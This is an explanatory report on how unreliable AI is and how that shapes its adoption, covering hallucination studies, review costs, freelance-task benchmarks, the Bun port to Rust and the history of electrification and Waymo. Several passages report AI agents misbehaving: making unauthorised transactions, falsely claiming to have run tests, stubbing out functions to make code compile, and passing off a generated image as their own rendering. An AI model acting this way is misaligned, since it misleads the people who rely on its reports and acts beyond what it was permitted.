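Measuring how often a model hallucinates requires a known set of questions. In 2024, Stanford researchers tested specialised legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 questions, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the responses. The tools searched real legal databases, so access to the right documents wasn't enough to prevent hallucinations. The figures are a poor guide to how often lawyers encounter them in 2026, because the products have changed and the researchers chose some questions to be difficult.

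### How much of the reliability problem is hallucination?

Hallucination accounts for most of the problem when the product is information, such as a news summary or a legal memo, but a smaller part when an agent takes actions. An airline's agent, for instance, can charge the wrong amount without telling the customer anything false. Better factual knowledge would also have prevented few of the unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's tests of office work, which it designed to provoke mistakes. Without instructions about when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol made such transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 7.4% and 4.3%.

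False statements still matter when models work as agents, because users often rely on an agent's own report of what it did. An ordinary bug is much more dangerous when the agent says it has checked the code. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose to elicit dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by claiming to have run tests it had never run.

Abstention mainly improves what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability. If GPT-5-thinking-mini had declined every SimpleQA question it got wrong, it would have stated no falsehoods but still answered only 22% of the questions. That would greatly help a person who can take over the rest, because they wouldn't need to check the answers it did give. An agent working alone overnight would stop more often. Current models are also some way from declining at the right moments, as agents showed on open-ended tasks,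 where they were poor at telling their successes from their failures. Eliminating hallucination would therefore make AI much safer to use with a person nearby, but would help less with unsupervised work.

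## How far does unreliability limit what AI is used for?

An AI system that often makes mistakes can still be worth using if a person can find the mistakes cheaply. Suppose a reviewer charges $20 to check a piece of work and catches every error. Skipping the review saves $20 each time, so it pays only if the error rate multiplied by the damage an error does is below $20. If an error does $1,000 of damage, the error rate must be below 2%. If it does $100,000 of damage, the rate must be below 0.02%, or one in 5,000. (Damage here means the cost on top of redoing the work, which someone has to do in either case.)

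AI can be worth using at much lower accuracy if someone reviews its work. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for the same job and does it from scratch whenever the AI's version fails the review. If running the AI costs almost nothing, each attempt costs $20 to review and each success saves $200, so the customer breaks even at a success rate of 10%. If an uncaught error does $1,000 of damage, the customer should drop the review only when the success rate passes 98%. In this example, AI is worth using only with review when its success rate is between 10% and 98%.

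Real reviewers also miss errors. A reviewer who catches only half of them prevents half the damage, so a review is worth paying for only when the error rate is above 4%, instead of 2%. Careless reviewing therefore gives managers a reason to stop paying for reviews.

This arithmetic helps explain why coding assistants spread before unattended agents did. A compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, rejects many mistakes within seconds, and automatic tests find more. Colleagues can review a proposed change before anyone merges it into the main code, and developers can usually undo a bad change later. Programmers had these safeguards before they had AI, so an assistant could be useful long before it was reliable. An unattended agent that pays invoices or writes to customers acts before anyone checks its work, and its owner may be unable to reverse what it did.

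Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, finds the largest productivity gains in structured work whose output is easy to monitor. In the studies it covers, AI raised marketing output by 50%, software development productivity by 26%, and customer support productivity by about 15%. Easy checking may explain this pattern, but so may the fact that developers can train models more effectively on tasks that a computer can score.

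### Tests of unattended work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could complete paid freelance projects from start to finish. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the test has 240 projects from 23 fields and represents more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The projects include architecture, video animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and paid $200, according to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

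An agent succeeds if its work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. Three people rate each piece of work as failing, meeting or exceeding that standard, and the majority decides. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators. But evaluators can easily agree when nearly all the work fails. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence that evaluators agree on borderline cases.

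In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, both give 16.1%.) If the odds of success kept growing at that pace, the best agents would complete half of the projects by early 2027. But part of the increase came from a better set-up, which may not improve as much again. The researchers gave the newer models a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work until it found the work acceptable or the money ran out.

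Even the best score is too low to save most clients money. On a $200 project, an agent that succeeds 15.8% of the time saves about $32 on average. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project, and if it spent more than about $32, the client would lose money even before paying anyone to review the result. This calculation treats failed projects as worthless, but a freelancer might need less time to finish a decent draft than to start over.

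Checking this kind of work is expensive. The researchers built an automated judge, a leading AI agent that opened each file and decided whether a client would accept the work. They adjusted it until it matched human ratings of older models. On newer models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.25% and 8.33%. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model. A reviewer could only discover this by opening the 3D model in the right software. If AI's failures start to look more professional, the $20 review may become a $50 one, which would partly cancel the benefit of fewer failures.

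Agents were no less likely to complete projects that took people longer. They still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding projects that would take a person hours. A firm therefore can't decide which work to delegate to agents by looking at how long it takes staff.

Success rates are higher on tests of ordinary office tasks, largely because those tasks require less. Raters for Mertens and colleagues judged 60% of answers usable without edits, but those answers were short texts, whereas a freelance project requires finished files in professional formats. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index along with GDPval and APEX-Agents, two tests of digital office work. They expect progress on all three to track real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores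 wouldn't mean AI could take over whole occupations, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained.

### Who uses AI, and for what

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 about AI in their organisations. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their company was scaling AI agents, meaning it had moved beyond pilot projects in at least one part of the business. That share was up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, it stayed at 22%.

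These deployments have yet to show up widely in profits. Only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. The 37% includes respondents who reported even a small effect, so it could stay flat while the effects grew. But the share reporting large effects, at least 5% of operating profit, has also stayed at about 6%.

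Stanford's index reported that the use of agents in 2025 was in single digits across nearly all business functions. This evidence is probably not independent of McKinsey's, since both give the same figure for overall adoption that year, 88% of organisations.

Official figures are far lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. Comparisons with earlier years are misleading because the Bureau changed its question in November 2025, from whether firms used AI in producing goods or services to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

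The Census also counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms use AI, but those firms employ 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% use it. Most adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions.

Two-thirds of the firms in that study that use AI do so only to augment tasks, and only 2% report that AI has reduced employment. This is consistent with AI output needing to be checked, since firms mostly use AI where a person remains involved. But a worker can use AI to help with a task and pass on the result unread, so these figures don't prove that anyone checks each output.

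Individual workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. A worker can check a chatbot's draft on the spot without any new procedures, while an employer that builds AI into its billing has to decide who will check the bills.

### When AI writes faster than people can review

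As AI produces more work, the people who check it have less time for each piece. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers a year to double the number of pull requests they merged, using AI. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

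| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and his colleagues are more cautious about how much of the doubling AI caused. Their preferred estimate, which compares developers with their own colleagues in the same month, is an increase of 46%.

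The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. In terms of the earlier example, the company acted as if human review was no longer worth doing for about a third of its changes.

The available evidence doesn't show that this was a mistake. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before. They also weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones introduced by AI.

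In open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, many developers evidently also stop checking AI-written code before AI is dependable. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests (proposed changes) written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. When people do review AI-written code, it may take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human code.

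*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared AI's effect on the amount of code developers write with its effect on the software they release. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

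The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work at each later stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that neither can easily replace the other. Suppose the two count equally, so that output is (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where A is the supply of code from AI, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, output rises by 24% when A triples and by 26% when A becomes infinite.

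Some of that human effort is needed only because AI makes mistakes, so more reliable AI would free it. But people also have to decide what to build and when to release it, and customers have to want it. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large app marketplaces they examined, but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. Apps would still need customers even if AI wrote perfect code. The data exclude software that companies write for internal use, where the gains might be larger.

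### Other reasons for slow deployment

Running costs are another possible reason that organisations limit their use of AI. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said these costs had limited theirs. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. Heavy use of agents can therefore be expensive, but cost can't explain why a firm doesn't use a cheap chatbot. Unreliability also adds to costs, since developers often make agents more dependable by paying for extra attempts and for other agents to check the work.

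Integration, the work of connecting AI to a firm's data and software, is probably a larger obstacle. AEI, an American think tank, reviewed business surveys and found that managers blamed fragmented and poor-quality data, separate computer systems and the difficulty of measuring results. A study by He and colleagues found a related pattern within a single company, where adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from no effect. The older code may be harder to work with, or AI may make more mistakes in it.

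Liability limits what AI is used for mainly by making its errors more expensive. The New York lawyers who filed six invented cases were fined $5,000. If checking a brief cost $20, a firm facing that fine should skip the check only if fewer than one brief in 250 contained an invented case. The legal research tools that Stanford tested in 2024 hallucinated in at least 17% of their responses. A firm that could pass the liability to the AI's developer would tolerate more errors, even though the AI would be no more reliable.

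Habit also limits how AI is used. An MIT Sloan article based on survey data from 2018, before current language models, suggested that the biggest barriers to AI may be inertia and the cost of adjusting, as they had been for the internet and word processors. Adjustment took months even at the company with the doubling target, where managers pushed for it. Developers there produced about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and about twice as many after nine months. The models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of that from the effect of the developers' growing experience.

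The evidence suggests that unreliability affects how firms use AI more than whether they use it. About four in five American firms use no AI in any business function, not even for drafts that a person would check. Since supervised use can be worthwhile even at low success rates, habit, integration or a lack of suitable work better explains why most of these firms don't use AI. Among firms that do, unreliability is a natural reason to keep people involved. More reliable systems could therefore fairly quickly change how current users work, without doing much to speed up adoption elsewhere. Tinkoff and colleagues likewise write that an organisation's ability to absorb change is increasingly the limiting factor, although McKinsey earns money by helping organisations do that.

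### The Bun port

In May 2026 one engineer used an unreliable AI to do a very large job that had to be right. Bun runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, and its command-line tool is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes having Claude translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result looking good.

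Up to about 64 copies of a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 worked at once. The job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have spent that time.

The agents made many mistakes. None of the first draft worked, and at one point the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Early on, the agents interfered with each other's files. Later, when Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty placeholders. These early attempts would have scored very low on accuracy.

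The job succeeded because Sumner could detect most of the errors automatically. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and he asked for a close translation so that a reviewer could compare the two versions side by side. Bun also had more than 60,000 tests, which made over a million checks. The team had written them in TypeScript, so they worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on every type of computer that Bun supports and he had confirmed that the agents had not deleted or skipped any tests.

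Before the tests could run, at least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, with instructions to assume that it was wrong and find out why. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, so the copy that wrote the code couldn't persuade them with its explanation. When Sumner noticed a repeated mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

This arrangement falls between augmentation and automation. The port added more than a million lines of code, or about 92,000 a day, which is too many for anyone to read carefully. Sumner read a lot of the code, but mostly he made sure that the checks were working. Merging the code did not release it to the public, which limited the damage that a missed error could do.

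Some errors still got through. By July, the team had found and fixed 19 that the translation had introduced, mostly where similar code behaves differently in the two languages. In one case, the line that updated a list of files was inside a check called an assertion. Zig always runs that code, but the Rust version that users receive leaves out that kind of assertion, so the list was never updated. The fault didn't appear in the version that developers use for testing. But the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

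Anthropic has used the Rust version in Claude Code, its programming assistant, since 17 June, and Sumner says that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found evidence of the switch in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained Bun 1.4.0 when the latest official release was still 1.3.14.

The port is strong evidence that large, important jobs don't always have to wait for reliable models. But it depended on tests that people had spent years writing, and few jobs come with anything similar. When a client orders a new ring design, there is no earlier ring to check it against and no program that can tell good work from bad. The method should be easiest to apply to jobs that replace a working system, such as moving a company's records to a new database, because the old system can supply the correct results. For other jobs, someone first has to define a correct result precisely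 enough for a computer to check, which may take longer than doing the job.

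## How long did earlier technologies take to become dependable and widely used?

A technology can work well for decades before it changes how most firms operate. In the April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who later worked on the Princeton reliability study, argued that the same will be true of AI. They compared it with electricity and self-driving cars, which spread slowly for different reasons. Factory owners could buy working electric motors but gained little from them for about forty years because they hadn't redesigned their factories. Self-driving cars use ordinary roads, and passengers need no new skills, but engineers took decades to make the cars safe enough to carry anyone without a driver.

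### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still be a major one. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed summary, lists the essay's four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way of training models. Developers turn it into products. People and firms adopt the products. Organisations then change their procedures and structures, and governments change their laws, to suit the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor call this last stage diffusion. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan used programming as an example. Language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, early adopters make simple apps with it, and the eventual change might be software tailored to each person.

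Developers can't rush through the early stages, because they need lessons from the later ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human chess player after three hours of playing against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn on real roads. Better software lets the car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data for improving the software. That cycle has taken more than two decades. According to the essay, much of AI will probably develop more like the car, because firms keep much of what they know secret or never write it down, and society limits experiments on people. Tests before release can also mislead. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

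Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they therefore found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new readers. In May 2026 they acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help, but still expected the labour market to change slowly.

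They also dispute that people are adopting AI unusually fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Personal computers took three years to reach 20% of adults, but a computer cost far more, and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is hard to test. They call its core almost tautological, and they decline to describe what 2035 might look like because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Almost anyone can agree that several steps separate an invention from its effects, but people disagree about how long those steps take. Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence on that question is historical.

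### Why electric motors did little for factories at first

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why productivity growth had been disappointing while computers were spreading, and found a precedent in the dynamo, which generates electricity. Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1899 and took about two more decades to pass half, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online reading guide to David's paper. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) dates the surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War.

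A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts and belts throughout the building. Owners stacked the floors around the engine, all the belts ran at the same speed, and the position of each machine depended more on the shafts than on the order of the work. When factories first adopted electric motors, many owners used them to turn the old shafts, with each motor driving a group of machines. This saved some energy but did not change the building or the flow of work.

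The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of production, spread them over a single floor, and stop one without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concluded that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and equipment. David attributed the delay partly to finances. An old factory that still made money wasn't worth tearing down, so firms had to wait until they built new plants to use the new layout.

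A firm that uses AI to write the same memos for the same meetings is still at the stage when factories attached a motor to the old shaft. So were the GitHub developers whose code output rose much faster than their software releases, because people still did the later steps at their old speed. At the company with the doubling target, the older code repositories were like the old factories, since AI helped developers much less there.

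The delay would probably be shorter for office work than it was for electrification, because a manager can change who approves an invoice without waiting for a building to wear out. Second Thoughts adds that AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies required people to rearrange the jobs. A capable agent might also help plan the new arrangement.

### Self-driving cars from 1986 to 2026

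In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, traced the technology back to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. He said that in about 2014 a friend at what is now Waymo took him around Palo Alto in a car that drove perfectly, and he thought a product was very close. Waymo began offering fully autonomous rides in San Francisco about eight years later, in 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

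Growth after that was fast. Waymo (2023) reported its first million miles without a human driver in February 2023. By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million, having doubled about every five months on average. Paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five metropolitan areas within a week, according to Lambert's *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). By November it was operating in 15 cities. Tesla had 42 driverless cars registered in Texas in May and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

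Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The figures count every crash of each kind, regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles, through June 2026 | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

These figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, when average human drivers would have had about 58. Three is a small number, but even an expected count of nine, roughly the top of a 95% range, would be less than a sixth of the human figure. Waymo has an interest in the result, but others can check its work because it uses crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that analysts note the cars drive only on city roads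 Waymo has already mapped.

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, so they are a separate problem. Waymo had been carrying passengers on freeways in five areas. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to overtake police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Waymo bị cấm chạy trên cao tốc*, a Vietnamese news report. Earlier in the year, floodwater washed a Waymo car off a road in San Antonio, and the company recalled its vehicles.

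A car with an excellent average record can therefore still fail in situations that most human drivers handle easily. This fits Marcus's account of distribution shift, but it also shows that a system with this weakness can be safer than people overall, as long as its operator keeps it to conditions it can handle. Waymo was able to carry half a million passengers a week without first solving every rare case because it limited where its cars went.

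Waymo also needed remote workers to help its cars when the software couldn't determine what to do. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and the cars, which stop when they need help, sent more requests at once than the workers could handle. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and that one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

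Waymo still doesn't make a profit, even with more than 4,000 vehicles, according to GSMinfo. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy told Patel that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only its first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work, which he called "a march of nines". If he is right, the failure rate falls exponentially as effort rises, but each step prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before. In 10,000 attempts, going from 90% to 99% prevents 900 failures, the next nine prevents 90, and the one after that prevents 9. A company will stop early if its errors do little harm, but if they kill people it has to keep working on improvements that hardly anyone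 notices.

Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. Ord's model of a constant failure rate gives a similar figure, about two years per nine, if task horizons double every seven months, but only 13 months if they double every four. The similarity is weak evidence, because Karpathy was estimating from memory and said he wasn't sure of the number. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it may not take the same amount of time, since a company that doubles its effort might halve the wait.

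Waymo's recent record shows no sign of a tenfold drop in injury crashes. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 170 million miles, and the figure was the same after 271 million. But about half of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions. In many of those the other driver may be to blame, so at some point further reductions will depend on other people driving more safely.

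Patel raised two objections to using cars as a guide to AI. First, he argued that self-driving developers spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which now come with a general-purpose model, so moving such a model into a new line of work might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Second, an extra copy of a model costs far less than an extra car. Karpathy doubted the first objection because he thinks language models still have too many gaps, but he largely accepted the second and said software is vastly easier to change than anything physical. Waymo's expansion gives Patel's comparison some support, since later cities took the company much less time than the first ones.

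### Which work resembles driving?

Karpathy said the march of nines matters most where failure does serious damage. How easily a person can check the work probably matters as much. Someone supervising a self-driving car has to watch the road constantly and be ready to take over within seconds, which takes about as much time as driving. A car that drives itself correctly 95% of the time therefore saves its owner very little work. A draft report that is right 95% of the time can save hours, because a person can check it after it is written.

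| Kind of work | When an error does harm | Does it resemble driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts, summaries and prototypes | Only after a person has accepted the work | Hardly |
| Refunds and bookings without review | At once, though the firm can often put it right | Partly |
| Software that stores personal data | After release, and perhaps long before anyone notices | Partly |
| Control of vehicles, surgical robots or power plants | At once, and sometimes permanently | Closely |

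Within the same occupation, some uses of AI require much more reliability than others. In 2024 about 12% of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, according to a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Unreliable AI can help with this because the doctor still decides. Software that prescribed drugs by itself would need to be much more reliable, as a driverless car does.

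Karpathy compared professional programming to driving because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel pointed out that agents produce code continuously, so even very rare errors would soon occur. He estimated that human drivers make one mistake every seven years. If each of a firm's 1,000 coding agents made one disastrous mistake every seven years, the firm would have a disaster about every two and a half days. Still, programmers can test code and release it to a few users first, as the Bun port showed, whereas a driving mistake takes effect before anyone can check it. Programming is therefore most like driving when a fault is both serious and hard to detect.

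The problem seen in the San Francisco power cut could also arise in office work. A firm might assign one person to help 50 AI agents because the agents rarely get stuck. That works if they get stuck at different times, but if a supplier changes its website overnight, all 50 may need help on the same morning.

Waymo's history suggests a rough schedule for the work that most resembles driving. The company took about eight years to get from a perfect demonstration to driverless rides in San Francisco, and about twelve to reach 15 cities. The same intervals, counted from the agents of 2025, would end in 2033 and 2037. A single case can't support dates this exact, and today's agents start with far more general knowledge than a car had in 2014. The schedule doesn't apply to work that a person can check easily, because firms can start using AI for that work before the AI is dependable.

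### A billion users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. This growth didn't require manufacturers to build fleets or cities to issue permits. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against a popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months because it showed only curious early adopters and growth had slowed sharply afterwards, but the slowdown was temporary.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection, that "deployment is not diffusion", still holds. Someone who asks for one recipe adds as much to a count of weekly users as someone who works with AI all day. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor think instant access makes adoption feel faster than it is, because people have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as they hear of it, and they usually decide not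 to.

ChatGPT's growth is closer to the spread of electric light than to the redesign of factories for electric power. A household could fit a light bulb without changing anything else, and a person can use a chatbot the same way. Reorganising a firm requires many people to change how they work at the same time, and most American firms don't use AI yet.

New firms could speed up adoption because they have no old procedures to replace, just as new factories in the 1920s had no old drive shafts. Second Thoughts suggests that these firms might take customers from slower competitors. That can happen quickly in software or advertising but is much less likely where a regulator or public body controls the work. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of keeping it have become obvious.

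## What could bring reliable AI sooner, and what dates do forecasters give?

Waymo had to make one driver dependable, because a car gets a single attempt at each turn. A firm using AI for office work can instead have a model do the same job several times, so the whole system may become reliable before the model does. Computers already work this way. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) points out that networks and memory chips constantly lose or flip single bits, and error correction repairs them before anyone notices.

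### Retrying until a checker accepts

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of its attempts at a job, and a checker passes all the correct work but lets through a tenth of the faulty work. Out of 100 attempts, the checker accepts 80 correct ones and 2 faulty ones and rejects the other 18. About 2.4% of the accepted results are wrong, compared with 20% without the checker. Retrying replaces the 18 rejected attempts but doesn't lower the 2.4%, because each new attempt is as likely to get a mistake past the checker. Lowering that rate requires a better checker. One that let through only a hundredth of the faulty work would reduce it to about 0.25%.

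The same checker does worse with a weak agent. If the agent succeeded 20% of the time, about 29% of the results the checker accepted would be wrong. In the Remote Labor Index, the automated judge accepted almost three times as much of GPT-5.5's work as people did, so at least 65% of what it accepted was substandard. An agent that retried until this judge accepted its work would therefore mostly deliver bad projects.

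### Voting on a million steps

Majority voting puts the same question to a model several times and takes the most common answer. It needs no checker, only a way to tell when two answers match. If each answer is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over three answers is right 97.2% of the time, and over five answers 99.1%.

Meyerson and colleagues tested the limits of voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six discs but failed almost every time with more.

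The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first. Each copy got the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. Since no copy saw the full record, old mistakes couldn't lead to new ones the way they had in Sinha and colleagues' experiments. For each move, the system kept asking new copies until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because those were wrong more often. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

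If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, voting until one answer leads by k votes selects the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). The table applies this formula to the 20-disc puzzle.

| Success rate per vote | Lead needed for a 95% chance of a perfect solution | Average votes per move |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
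| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

Even the model in the last row would have practically no chance of finishing without voting. With voting, a model that errs ten times as often costs only about a third more to run. Cutting a model's error rate tenfold, which may take developers a year or two, saves about one vote per move.

The steps between votes have to be small. If each copy had to make 1,000 moves before a vote and got 99% of single moves right, only about one copy in 23,000 would get all 1,000 right. The system would need tens of thousands of attempts before two correct copies could agree.

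The experiment also left out much of what makes real work hard. The researchers supplied the strategy, and a programmer could solve the puzzle with a few lines of ordinary code, as they acknowledge. They say their result is about execution, meaning following a known plan. Voting is harder to use for making the plan, because two good plans for a marketing campaign, for example, won't match word for word. The researchers have begun testing a version that decides how to divide up the task, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers.

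### When models make the same mistake

Voting works only if the wrong answers don't agree with each other. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of votes that are right as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N, where N is the number of votes, p is the probability that each is right, and ρ is the correlation between any two. The N votes are therefore worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 votes are worth about 8 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 10.

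Measured correlations can be much higher. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty estimates from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent ones. Thirty from different models were worth only about 1.7, because the models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

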